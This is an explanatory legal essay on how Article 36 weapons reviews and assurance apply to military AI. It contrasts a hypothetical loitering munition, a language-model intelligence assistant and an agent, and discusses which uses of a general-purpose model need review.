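# Legal review and assurance of task-specific and general-purpose military AI

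## Weapons reviews, assurance and the two kinds of AI system

A legal review is a state's own assessment of whether its armed forces could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Reviewers judge the weapon mainly against international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and is also called the law of armed conflict. Engineers also test whether the weapon behaves as its makers claim. Both jobs are fairly manageable for an artillery shell, which has one function and effects that engineers can measure on a range. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes both jobs harder, and how much harder depends a good deal on whether the system does one bounded job or rests on a model that can attempt almost any task and that its supplier keeps updating.

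### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts only one earlier treaty reference to such reviews, in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which renounced small explosive projectiles. Buchan (2026) traces the obligation back to that declaration in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. During the drafting of the Protocol, some states wanted a special international mechanism to judge new weapons. According to *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, the proposal won little support and reviews remained the responsibility of each state.

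Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the Protocol or any other international rule that binds that state.

The duty to review a weapon applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. The ICRC recommends a review at the earliest possible stage, and in any case before use. Buchan expects a light review when a state first studies a weapon, a more intensive one during development, and perhaps a streamlined one before entry into service if the earlier reviews found no problem. Acquiring a weapon includes buying it, and a buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or on another government's review. This matters for AI because private firms develop so much of it.

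The terms "weapon", "means of warfare" and "method of warfare" determine what must be reviewed, though the Protocol defines none of them. A weapon is usually understood as an instrument for attacks, a means of warfare as other equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability, and a method as the way forces use either. It is less obvious whether a decision-support system, which informs or recommends military decisions without itself applying force, fits any of these categories.

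The phrase "in some or all circumstances" covers two cases. If every use of a weapon would be unlawful, the state must not field it, but if only some uses would be, the reviewer can approve it with conditions of use, such as limits on targets, place, time, environment and human involvement. Goussac and Liivoja, who also wrote the Lieber Institute article, think in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) that a review of an AI system should normally end in such conditions rather than a single verdict, because the lawfulness of many of these systems depends more on the circumstances of use than on their design.

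Article 36 does not specify how a state must conduct the review. A standing committee can do it, or one official with the right expertise, and most states keep the results secret. Military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Goussac and Liivoja conclude that national reviews are the main way for a state to demonstrate that it can use its systems lawfully. Outsiders therefore have to trust much of what states say about their systems.

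### Parties, non-parties and policy

The Protocol had 174 parties in June 2024 (ICRC, 2024). Jevglevskaja's *International Law and Weapons Review* lists the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey among the states that are not parties.

The United States and Israel still review new weapons as a matter of national policy. The US defence department's law of war manual bases the requirement on department policy, and the United States has told a UN expert group that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel first described its approach in public in 2016. It praised reviews as the best way for a state to ensure it uses only lawful means of warfare, and noted in the same statement that Article 36 does not bind it. A government can rewrite its own policy without breaking a treaty. Policy can also be narrower than the Protocol. Buchan points out that the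 United States reviews weapons and weapon systems, but not means and methods of warfare more generally.

Buchan calls it a difficult question whether Article 36 binds these states anyway as customary law, which arises when states widely follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it. He raises two problems. Many parties to the Protocol probably conduct no reviews. Non-parties' conduct is the best evidence of a rule independent of the treaty, but the only two non-parties known to conduct reviews have not accepted a duty to do so. The available counts support his first point. In 2006 the ICRC could confirm review procedures in nine states. Jevglevskaja later found at least twenty, but her figure includes some, such as Russia and Italy, that had only asserted at UN meetings that they comply.

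Another legal route is Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions, in which states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law. The United States and Israel are parties to those Conventions. Buchan, Goussac and Liivoja argue that a state breaches this undertaking if it fields a weapon without checking that it can use the weapon lawfully, and the ICRC takes a similar view. For Buchan, the duty is narrower than Article 36 because it concerns only IHL and applies just before fielding, whereas Article 36 covers all international law from the study stage onwards. Goussac and Liivoja stress that the duty is wider in other respects, since its wording is not limited to new weapons, means and methods or to the period before use. Both observations can be right, but the second is more useful for software that changes after fielding.

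### The rules a reviewer applies

After deciding that Article 36 applies, a reviewer looks for a treaty that specifically bans or restricts the weapon, as treaties do for chemical and biological weapons. Most weapons have no such treaty, so their review depends mainly on the general rules. The reviewer applies these rules to the weapon's normal or expected use, not to every conceivable misuse.

Two of the general rules concern the weapon itself. One is the ban on indiscriminate weapons, which covers any weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. According to the ICRC's summary of Article 51(4), such a weapon strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction.

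Article 35 bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, including to enemy soldiers. The ICRC has tried to set objective criteria, but Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, observes that the ban's exact meaning remains unclear. Whether an AI weapon breaks the ban will usually depend on its warhead, not its software. Both matter in Buchan's example of an autonomous incendiary weapon, which a reviewer should allow to attack structures and empty vehicles, but not people.

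The other three rules concern particular attacks. Distinction requires an attacker to aim at a specific military objective. A soldier who fires blindly into a wood because the leaves rustled probably breaks this rule. A soldier who fires at the same rustling in enemy territory, after intelligence reports of an ambush from that wood, probably does not.

Proportionality forbids an attack on a military objective if the attacker expects harm to civilians or civilian objects that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether that harm is excessive depends on the value of the target and on the scale and nature of the harm.

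The duty to take precautions also requires a commander to do everything feasible to reduce the expected harm, even when it is not excessive, for example by waiting until fewer civilians are nearby or choosing a smaller munition.

A reviewer cannot judge compliance with these last three rules in advance, because it depends on facts that a commander learns on the day. The reviewer can, however, ask whether the system makes compliance harder and attach conditions or warnings. Buchan applies this to Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that, according to accounts he cites, tracks suspected fighters to their homes. Using it for this purpose brings strikes close to families and neighbours. He would have the review warn commanders of that risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before any attack.

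Rules outside IHL can also matter. A system for mass surveillance may interfere with the right to privacy under human rights law, though lawyers dispute how far that right applies in wartime or abroad. Lawyers also disagree about the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Some treat the clause as a standard in its own right, which would weigh heavily against weapons that target people autonomously. Buchan finds too little support for that view in state practice and uses the clause only to help interpret other rules.

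### Legal review and assurance

Legal review determines whether a state's forces can use a weapon lawfully. A state may well want to know whether the weapon is efficient, ethical or worth its price, but on Buchan's reading Article 36 requires only the legal assessment. Assurance means gathering evidence and using it to argue that a system will behave as claimed under stated conditions. Most of the evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV).

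The lawyer still depends on the engineer's test results. A reviewer has to foresee what a weapon will do, and Goussac and Liivoja explain that for traditional weapons, reviewers draw on measured figures such as accuracy or error rate. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and picks its own targets. Suppose tests show that the vehicle distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does far worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer applies the rule of distinction to these results to reach a legal finding, and gives commanders a checklist that restricts the vehicle to conditions in which it can comply. Different test results would change the conditions in which the vehicle could lawfully be used.

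Thin evidence therefore has legal consequences. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict it to defensive use or stable environments, or require direct human control throughout, and may refuse approval if these limits are not enough. He also warns that if nobody can explain how a system separates combatants from civilians, even a good record may be "more luck than judgement". That seems too strong as a general rule, because good results in many realistic trials are evidence whether or not anyone can explain them. The concern is stronger where the battlefield differs from the test range, because the test score alone then gives little idea of what will happen. For the same reason, reliability (how often a system performs its task correctly under stated conditions) differs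 from predictability (how well people can foresee what it will do, and with what effects, in a given situation).

Evidence that a weapon works reliably does not make its purpose lawful. No state could lawfully field a weapon designed to hit civilians, for example, even if it passed every reliability test. According to the Lieber Institute article, states that conduct reviews generally treat them as legal advice, which decision-makers weigh with technical, operational and ethical advice. A finding that the expected use is unlawful should override the other advice, but a favourable review does not settle whether to buy the weapon.

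### Task-specific and general-purpose systems

A task-specific system does one bounded job, such as recognising a class of vehicle, and its developers build and test it for that job. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe how developers usually build such a system. They write about civilian uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but the engineering is much the same. Developers start from examples that pair inputs with correct answers, train the system to reproduce those answers, and hope that it will do as well on new inputs. To test it, they hold back some examples and count how often the system gets them right. The test has an obvious target and a bounded range of inputs, and another team with the same data can repeat it.

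A general-purpose model is a trained model that can attempt many tasks that nobody specified in advance. Large language models, which work with text, are the most familiar example. Developers train them largely by self-supervision, hiding words in ordinary writing and having the model predict them. This training does not target military tasks, but it produces an internal representation of language that lets the model attempt tasks for which nobody trained it. The European Union's AI Act uses a comparable test, based on "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Wang and colleagues consider a model general-purpose even after further training on one task, because that training only modifies a model that already works across many.

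The general-purpose system a military fields, though, always consists of a model together with its instructions, tools, data access and limits, and those additions can greatly narrow what it does. If the limits hold, a language model behind a form that accepts maintenance logs and returns part numbers can behave in far fewer unexpected ways than the same model with an open text box.

Breadth is therefore a matter of degree. A system that recognises forty kinds of vehicle in all weathers is broader than one that recognises a single kind in the desert, though both are task-specific. Language models can also be hard to classify. Wang and colleagues mention BERT, an earlier language model that learned by self-supervision but does not write fluent new text.

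### Breadth and autonomy

A system's breadth (how many tasks it can attempt) varies independently of its autonomy (what it does without a person). An autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once activated, may be very narrow.

| | A person decides on each use of force | The system selects and engages targets itself |
|---|---|---|
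| **Narrow** | An image classifier that flags one class of vehicle for an analyst | A ship's automatic close-in gun, which fires at incoming missiles |
| **Broad** | A language model that proposes targets | A language-model agent that chooses targets and launches weapons without approval |

Israel's Iron Dome belongs with the ship's gun in the table. According to Buchan, it identifies incoming projectiles, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and makes the final decision to intercept them, but it does only air defence. Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings and other structures as targets, belongs with the image classifier because human analysts vet its suggestions and officers make the decision. Its place in the table does not indicate how much harm a mistake can cause.

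### Three hypothetical systems

System A is a hypothetical loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives on it. Its developers trained it on labelled images of one class of armoured vehicle. After launch, it searches for that class and attacks without further approval, so it is narrow and autonomous. A reviewer can state its purpose in one sentence, and a tester knows it has made an error if it misses the vehicle or attacks something else.

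System B, also hypothetical, is an assistant built on a general-purpose language model. Intelligence staff use it to summarise reports and propose targets, and officers check the proposals and decide. It is a broad decision-support system, not a weapon. It would also accept a request to estimate civilian harm or translate an intercepted message, whether or not anyone had planned or tested for that.

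System C is a hypothetical agent, a system in which the model chooses its own steps and acts through software tools. It uses the same model as System B, but it can also task sensors, for instance by sending a drone for a second look, and draft strike orders. An officer approves every order, so System C is not an autonomous weapon system. However, it influences where the sensors point, and therefore part of what the officer sees before approving. If its owners removed the approval step and connected its orders directly to a weapon, System C would move into the last cell of the table without any change to the model.

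## Which AI systems need a legal review

System A, the loitering munition, needs a review under any reading of Article 36 because it is a weapon. System B, the intelligence assistant, applies no force, so whether a state has to review it depends on what the terms "weapon", "means" and "method" of warfare cover. Lawyers disagree most about "means".

### Weapons, means and methods

A weapon is an instrument for attacks, which IHL defines as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Many states also count the weapon system, meaning the weapon together with the equipment it needs to work. Buchan asks whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland give the example of a targeting sensor, which a reviewer must consider along with its missile system. Buchan treats all of Iron Dome as one weapon system because nothing interrupts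 the chain between identifying an incoming rocket and intercepting it.

Some AI software is therefore part of a weapon. This includes the image recognition software in System A, and it would include a language model that steered a munition, even if the model could also attempt many other tasks. A model that sends proposals to an officer is different, because the officer makes a decision between the model's output and any use of a weapon.

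"Means of warfare" has two common readings, which Klonowska (2022) sets out in a post on an ICRC blog. The older one takes "means and methods" together as the design of a weapon and the way forces use it, so "means" adds little to "weapon". The newer one treats means as a separate category. It draws largely on the work of Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces. His 2003 definition depends on whether an item has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Under this reading, a mine-clearing vehicle is a means of warfare even though it is not built to harm anyone.

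A method of warfare is a way of fighting. Buchan limits the term to how forces generally use a weapon or means, such as high-altitude bombing or drone swarm attacks, and excludes the tactics of particular units. Klonowska's examples include starvation and perfidy (feigning protected status to betray an enemy's trust), neither of which requires a particular weapon.

### The case for leaving decision support out

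The narrow definitions support excluding decision-support systems. Boothby's *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare* (2013) limits means of warfare to weapons, their platforms and associated equipment "used directly to deliver force during hostilities". A program that ranks buildings by their likely military use delivers no force, so it would fall outside this definition. Boothby also treats an injurious or damaging effect as the critical factor for every weapon, including software.

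Michael Schmitt is the general editor of the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to a post on the Völkerrechtsblog, he argues that offensive cyber tools lack a feature common to physical weapons, because they do not directly cause the final effect on the target. If that is true of malware that wrecks a turbine, it is even more clearly true of a list of proposed targets. Schmitt accepts, however, that cyber operations can be a method of warfare.

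Another argument against requiring a review is based on the officer's role. Whoever approves a strike must check the target, weigh the expected civilian harm and take precautions. Additional Protocol I separately requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders. The law on attacks therefore governs the decision whatever information the officer uses, and states don't conduct Article 36 reviews of human analysts. Goussac and Liivoja also acknowledge in their Lieber Institute article that armed forces have used software for decades without much worry about its legality.

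The argument from definitions is reasonable, and the Protocol's text does not rule it out. The argument from the officer's role is weaker, because a legal adviser at a command post sees one proposed strike at a time and cannot tell from it whether, for example, the software mistakes one kind of civilian building for a barracks one time in ten. Someone has to look at the test results for the whole system, and a legal review is an obvious time to do that.

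### The case for reviewing some of it

By contrast, *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) challenges the assumption that these systems merely help people to decide. The joint targeting cycle is the sequence of steps by which a force sets its aims, finds and selects targets, attacks them and assesses the results. Dorsey and Bo studied the reported Israeli use of decision support since October 2023, and argue that the software increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. By the time an officer decides, the system may already have determined which people and buildings are considered. Dorsey and Bo add that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can weaken the officer's check. Their case study relies on reports about secret systems, so its details may be wrong, but the point that the software narrows the options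 before the officer decides would hold for any force that builds its target lists this way.

Buchan applies McClelland's definition to three of the Israeli systems: Gospel, Where's Daddy? and Lavender, which marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. He classes all three as means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions, because they directly affect Israel's offensive capability by helping people find the enemy. He does not class software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate as a means of warfare.

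It seems right that Lavender needs a legal review and an ordinary mapping program does not, but the reason needs a better explanation. Supplying information to targeting staff cannot be enough to require a review, because maps do that too. A more convincing difference is that Lavender interprets its data to identify people who may be fighters, which is close to the judgement that the rule of distinction requires. A mapping program that labelled buildings as probable command posts would also need a review for this reason.

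### Klonowska's four criteria

Klonowska's chapter *Article 36* (2022) turns this intuition into a test, which she derives from the ways states have understood the three terms. A state should review an item before deploying it if the item meets all four criteria:

1. It poses a challenge to the application of IHL.
2. It is integral to military decision-making.
3. It has a significant impact on military operations.
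4. It contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

Her blog post words some of these criteria differently and illustrates them with facial recognition software that compares faces on a drone's camera with a database of suspected terrorists. If the software tends to misidentify some women, it meets the first criterion because its errors could lead to an unlawful attack. It meets the second if targeting staff rely on its matches in the steps that lead to an attack. Staff can come to rely on the software even if it only makes recommendations, because people lose the skill to do the task themselves and tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

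Klonowska's third criterion is whether the item interprets, translates or filters information before people receive it. Target recognition software does this, but a camera that only displays video does not. The fourth criterion limits review to items that a force intends to use in the conduct of hostilities, so a face-matching program used at the gate of a barracks would probably not qualify.

The first criterion makes sense as a low threshold, which a system meets if it could plausibly contribute to a violation. The purpose of the review is to determine whether forces can use the system lawfully, so the decision to hold a review cannot depend on already having a firm answer to that question.

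Reliance on an AI system can grow after it is fielded. Klonowska's thesis *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), which draws on interviews with military practitioners, describes attempts to raise users' trust in AI output by attaching confidence scores to it. A tool that staff first treated as a curiosity could become integral to their work within months, with no change in its official purpose. Reviewers should therefore consider how staff are likely to use the output, as well as the instructions in the manual.

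### What states have disclosed

There is little public evidence of how states decide which AI systems need a legal review, and most of it consists of definitions. Denmark reviews "all weapons, weapons systems and delivery systems". Even the Netherlands and Switzerland, which have considered the subject more publicly than most states, told a UN expert group in 2017 that it was "up for debate" which means of warfare other than weapons need a review.

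US policy is narrower because it covers only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 army regulation, which Buchan quotes, limited weapon systems to components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect". System B and Gospel would both fall outside that definition.

Germany and the United Kingdom interpret "methods of warfare" broadly. According to Klonowska's chapter, Germany includes planning, concepts and doctrines for military operations, and the United Kingdom includes military doctrine. A German or British doctrine of building target lists with a language model might therefore need a review even if the model did not. Buchan reads Klonowska as similarly concluding that decision-support systems are at least methods of warfare. In practice, a review of the doctrine would have to cover the software too, because it would be odd to ignore how well the software works.

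These definitions don't show what a ministry has done with a particular system. Buchan argues that Lavender is legally a means of warfare, but his argument is not evidence that Israel reviewed the system.

### Cyber tools as a precedent

Several states already accept that software can need a weapons review. CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects their positions in *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*. Australia said in 2020 that a cyber capability could need an Article 36 review "in certain circumstances". Canada took the same view in 2022 and added that not every cyber capability or activity would qualify as a weapon, means or method. Costa Rica considers the duty to review binding on all states as customary law, and in 2023 it gave ransomware meant for armed conflict as an example of what to review. Austria's 2024 position, which appears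 in CCDCOE's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, expressly lists software among the means of warfare.

These statements make it hard to argue that only hardware needs a review. They give less support for reviewing decision-support software, because cyber weapons are tools for causing harm, for instance by disabling a network. The nearest cyber equivalent of System B is espionage, and Klonowska accepts that passively collecting information lies outside review. She argues that targeting software belongs with the offensive tools because it turns information into a step in a chain of effects that ends in harm. This extends the precedent. Austria's definition, for example, covers software for conducting an attack "through cyber means", which does not describe software that lists buildings for aircraft to bomb.

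In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest that it could be useful to review AI systems the way cyber tools are often reviewed, while a force plans the operation. Germany points out that cyber tools usually exploit weaknesses specific to one target, so a force often develops the tool during planning. The legal review then overlaps with the duty to take precautions. This arrangement would suit software that a force adapts for one operation. It would suit a general-purpose model less well, because many headquarters may use the same model at once, and a lawyer planning a single operation is poorly placed to assess it for all of them.

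### Office software that later proposes targets

It is harder to decide whether a general-purpose model needs a legal review, because its use can change after it is bought. A classifier for armoured vehicles has a fairly clear purpose from the start. A defence ministry may buy a language model to draft letters and search regulations, and in that role the model is no more a means of warfare than a word processor. A year later, an intelligence cell may paste in intercepted messages and ask which buildings the enemy seems to be using. The use has changed, although the ministry has bought nothing new and the supplier may not have changed the model.

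Lawyers have proposed rules for simpler cases. Buchan would require a review of surveillance software developed for a state's police as soon as the state decides that the software would be useful in armed conflict. Vestner and Borgesano say that software not originally developed for military purposes should be reviewed when a state acquires it for use in conflict. Both rules depend on an identifiable decision, but a language model's use may change when a single analyst types a question.

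Article 36 applies to the "adoption" of a means of warfare as well as to its acquisition, and "adoption" is the better basis for review here. A force can be said to adopt a model for targeting when it lets its staff use the model for that purpose, regardless of when it bought the licence. The United Kingdom's stated practice of reviewing a system again after any change in its use fits this reading, but it requires the ministry to notice the change. One way to ensure that it does is a rule that nobody may use the model in targeting work until a lawyer has cleared that use, backed by access controls that keep targeting data out of the office version.

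### Three triggers applied to one model

A ministry might license one model and use it to order spare parts, summarise intelligence reports and propose targets. The ministry could decide what to review based on the product it bought, the function the model performs, or the effect of the output on a decision to use force.

| Use of the model | Product bought | Function performed | Effect on a decision to use force |
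|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering spare parts and planning deliveries | No review | No review | Usually no review, but a forecast of munition shortages could qualify |
| Summarising intelligence reports | No review | Review if the summaries feed targeting | Review if officers rely on the summaries |
| Proposing targets | No review | Review | Review |

Basing the need for legal review on the type of product is the easiest approach to administer, because procurement staff already classify what they buy. This approach fails for general-purpose models, because the same model can be used to propose targets and to order spare parts. Classifying the model as office software would leave its use in targeting unreviewed, while classifying it as a means of warfare would require a lawyer to review its use in ordering spare parts as well.

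A system's functions are a better trigger for legal review. Goussac and Liivoja favour this approach in their Lieber Institute article and credit it to Damian Copeland. The state lists what a system does, asks whether international law regulates any of those functions, and checks that its forces can comply. For example, the rules of distinction and precautions apply to proposing targets, but hardly any rules on the conduct of hostilities apply to ordering spare truck parts.

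It is hard to decide whether AI summarization needs a legal review, because the same function can support a budget meeting or an air strike. A report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, would include a surveillance system in legal reviews if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". By analogy, summaries need a review when they are for targeting staff but not when they are for the budget office.

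A model that only summarises reports can still affect a decision to attack. For example, three reports might place a command post in a building, while a fourth mentions that several families have moved into the ground floor. If the model's summary leaves out the fourth report, the officer would judge proportionality from false information, even though the model never proposed a target. Klonowska's third criterion covers this kind of filtering. System C would qualify for another reason as well, because it influences where the sensors are pointed.

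Of the possible triggers for legal review, a system's effect on commanders' decisions is the closest to the law's purpose, and it would cover software that produces misleading summaries. As the only trigger, however, it would cover too many systems. If a forecasting tool predicts that guided bombs will run out on Thursday, a commander could switch to unguided ones and harm more civilians, but few people would call the tool a means of warfare for that reason. Effects are also hard to know before a system is fielded, because a reviewer would need trials in which officers decided similar cases with and without the software.

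It is better to sort uses by function first, and to consider effects where function doesn't settle whether a use needs review, as with summaries. The ministry would then review the general-purpose system in a particular role. Approving it for work on spare parts would not authorize its use in targeting, even if the underlying model were the same.

### Common Article 1

Goussac and Liivoja think Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions requires a state to assess whether its forces can use a military AI capability lawfully, even if the capability is not a weapon, a means or a method. If so, the dispute over "means" matters less. In their view, the undertaking to "ensure respect" for IHL includes a duty of due diligence, so a state must take reasonable steps to prevent violations, and this assessment is one such step.

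CCDCOE lists Australia, the Netherlands and Switzerland among the states that share the ICRC's view that a duty to review new weapons follows from the duty to ensure respect for international humanitarian law (IHL). Switzerland also calls it "uncontested" that states must take preparatory measures to implement IHL.

It is unclear how much the argument from Common Article 1 proves. Jevglevskaja, whom Buchan quotes with approval, calls it "fallacious" to suggest that the article imposes a duty identical to Article 36. Buchan's version of the duty covers weapons, means and methods, so it would not require review of a system outside those categories. Goussac and Liivoja extend the duty to such systems because Common Article 1 is broadly worded, but the article does not mention reviews.

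A duty of due diligence normally leaves the state some choice of measures. A government could argue that it trains its officers, issues rules of engagement and has a lawyer advise on strikes, and that these steps are reasonable. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts similarly thought that, for cyber tools, a legal adviser at the relevant level of command could replace a formal review.

The government's reply is weak for System B because a lawyer who advises on single strikes cannot see a pattern of errors across hundreds of proposals. It is much stronger for a tool that translates road signs. Common Article 1 therefore gives a good reason to check targeting software before anyone relies on it, but leaves the form of the check fairly open.

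### Whether reviewers could cope

One objection is that reviewing so many systems would overwhelm the reviewers. Armed forces run a vast amount of software, and most of it affects operations in some way. Relatively few states are known to conduct reviews, and those that do need technical experts as well as lawyers. Reviewing a payroll system would leave them less time to review System A.

The objection is sound against a rule that every military program needs a full review, but the proposed thresholds are much narrower. Klonowska's criteria are cumulative, so an item must meet all of them to need a review. Payroll software fails because it plays no part in any decision to attack. Weather forecasting is a closer case, since strike planners rely on it and it processes raw data. But it draws no conclusion about who or what is a lawful target and will seldom plausibly lead to a violation, so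 it should usually fail the first criterion.

The depth of the review can also vary. Buchan accepts a light review when a state first studies a weapon, and a ministry could similarly begin with a short form that asks what the software will do, who will receive its output and whether that output feeds targeting. Most programs would need only this form. But Goussac and Liivoja warn that lawyers can argue so narrowly about whether something is "new" or a "means" that a useful safeguard is never applied.

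General-purpose models create more work under this arrangement than other software, because staff keep finding new uses for them and each use needs at least the short form. A ministry can reduce the number of new uses by blocking those in targeting until it has cleared them. It then loses some of the flexibility it bought the model for, which will mainly affect intelligence and operations staff, who have the most reason to try something new.

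## Defining the use that is reviewed

A ministry can clear a general-purpose system for one role and bar it from another only if someone has defined each role in writing. Reviewers of ordinary weapons also have to describe a use before they can judge it, and their standard phrase for what they judge is the weapon's "normal or expected use".

### The ICRC's standard

The phrase comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Additional Protocols, and the ICRC repeats it in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006). Reviewers need not analyse every possible misuse, since soldiers can use almost any weapon unlawfully.

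Without this limit no weapon could pass review, because soldiers can use any weapon unlawfully, for example by shooting a prisoner with a rifle. The commentary contrasts poison, which is unlawful however it is used, with a precise weapon that a soldier turns on civilians, where only the method is unlawful. But the ICRC concludes that nobody can assess a weapon without considering how forces will use it, and that the same weapon may pass in one use and fail in another. Reviewers should therefore read the doctrine, rules of engagement and operating procedures along with the technical specification.

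The guide is now twenty years old and does not mention AI. Patrick Griffiths wrote in 2019, in *Keeping up with conflict* for The Strategist, that an update was on the way. In *Weapons and international humanitarian law* (2024), a paper for a Red Cross and Red Crescent meeting, the ICRC confirmed that it had decided to update the guide, partly because new technologies are difficult to review. In August 2026 the ICRC's web page for the guide mentioned no revised edition, so the 2006 text appears to be current.

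### Foreseeable misuse

Some misuse is easy to predict even though nobody approves it. The ICRC says states need not foresee "all possible" misuses, but that does not seem to excuse them from considering the likely ones. It seems best to read "expected" as a factual word, meaning how forces will probably use the weapon, even if that differs from the manual. If exercises show that crews regularly let a munition search for longer than its tested time because relaunching is inconvenient, those longer searches are part of the expected use, and the reviewer should either assess them or have the engineers prevent them. A deliberate attack on a hospital would still be misuse rather than expected use.

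The review should also cover enemy interference. Buchan gives the example of someone altering a school bus so that a targeting system mistakes it for a military transport, an error that involves no misuse by the system's owners. Since enemies routinely try to deceive each other's sensors, a reviewer should treat deception as part of the operating environment, like bad weather.

### Writing down the use of System A

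The ICRC advises reviewers to start with a technical description that includes the intended use and the types of target. They then look at the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the area the weapon covers, and whether its effects can be limited in time and space. For System A, the loitering munition, the statement of use might read:

System A attacks one class of armoured vehicle. It searches open desert or farmland by day, in no more than light rain or dust, using a visible-light camera and an infrared camera. The operator sets a search area of at most 20 square kilometres that contains no town or village. The munition searches for at most 30 minutes and then disarms itself. Before launch, the operator confirms from intelligence less than an hour old that vehicles of this class in the area belong to the enemy. After launch, the operator can cancel the attack but does not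 have to approve it.

Each part of this statement helps the reviewer or the tester. The target class defines what counts as an error. The terrain, weather and sensor determine which images the engineers need for their tests. The limits on area and duration restrict how much can change between the operator's last check and the strike. A few civilian cars might enter the search area in half an hour, but a column of refugees could enter it in two days. The operator's role shows which judgements are not left to the munition.

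The target class also matters legally. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed that a future treaty should restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives "by nature" and ban autonomous weapons that target people directly. A military armoured vehicle is a military objective by nature, but a house becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, which a camera may be unable to detect. System A would probably satisfy both proposals, although its targets will usually have people inside.

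A reviewer can make the statement more specific by working through scenarios. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), has designed a field manual for this purpose, with realistic air, land and naval scenarios for autonomous weapons and questions about IHL compliance for each. For System A, a useful scenario might involve a captured vehicle that now carries wounded soldiers, because the munition would recognise the vehicle but not detect that its use had changed.

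System A's design would not prevent a careless unit from launching it over a snowy town, but the munition would still search for the same vehicle.

### Why design does not settle the use of System B

A reviewer who tries to write a similar statement for System B, the intelligence assistant, has trouble with the first sentence, because the user sets the task by typing an instruction and can set a different one a minute later. A request to summarise ten reports and a request to name the buildings the enemy is using go through the same text box to the same model. Terrain and weather have no direct equivalent. The nearest thing is probably the material that staff paste in: its language and length, the kind of source, and whether the enemy has planted false reports in it.

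Users also find new tasks for a system. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) call this "intention creep" and give the example of Project Maven, a US military system that began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it, and it later acquired targeting functions. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a shift can take a system outside its original review and require a new one. Maven began with a much narrower job than a language model can do, so the problem can also arise with task-specific systems, though it arises more easily with general-purpose ones.

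A new use can also make different law relevant. Goussac and Liivoja point out that a reviewer may have to consider human rights law if forces use a system below the threshold of armed conflict, and the law on the use of force if the system informs a decision to act in self-defence. If a headquarters moved System B from a war to border security, the reviewer would have to consider different rules even with the same software.

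The ICRC's standard still works for System B, but the reviewer has to apply it more to people's behaviour than to the design, by considering what intelligence staff will probably do with this tool and this data. They will almost certainly ask it to estimate civilian harm, because they need such estimates and the text box lets them ask. An analyst who does so is not abusing the system and may well be trying to be careful. The reviewer should therefore treat harm estimates as an expected use, even if the manual does not mention them, and either assess them or require the ministry to block them.

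### The model, the system or each use

A model by itself has no target, operator or area of operations. A ministry that submits only the model for review therefore gives the lawyer little to apply the rule of distinction to, even though one review could then serve every department. This is like reviewing an explosive before anyone has decided whether to put it in an artillery shell or a demolition charge. Some facts about the model are still worth collecting once for all departments, such as which languages it handles badly or whether an enemy could have tampered with its training data. Goussac and Liivoja warn that such tampering can cause errors that tests under normal conditions do not reveal.

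The ministry could instead review the whole general-purpose system, including its tools and limits. This gives the reviewer something definite to assess, such as whether the system can launch a weapon, which System C cannot. But if the system has an open text box, as System B does, a single review would have to cover a very wide range of tasks, and its conclusions would probably be too vague to be useful.

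Reviewing each use separately is the most precise option and the closest to the wording of Article 36, which refers to a weapon's "employment". Taken literally, however, this would mean reviewing every typed question, and a busy headquarters may produce thousands in a day. The reviewer therefore has to group the questions into kinds of use, such as using intercepted messages in one language to propose buildings as targets.

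The most workable arrangement is probably to review the system in each kind of use, with a shared file of facts about the model. The ICRC already recommends that reviewers archive their decisions, particularly to help with modified versions of weapons they have seen before. The same archive would help when staff propose a new use for a system already in service. However, one mistake in the shared file could affect every review that relies on it.

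### Conditions as guidance to commanders

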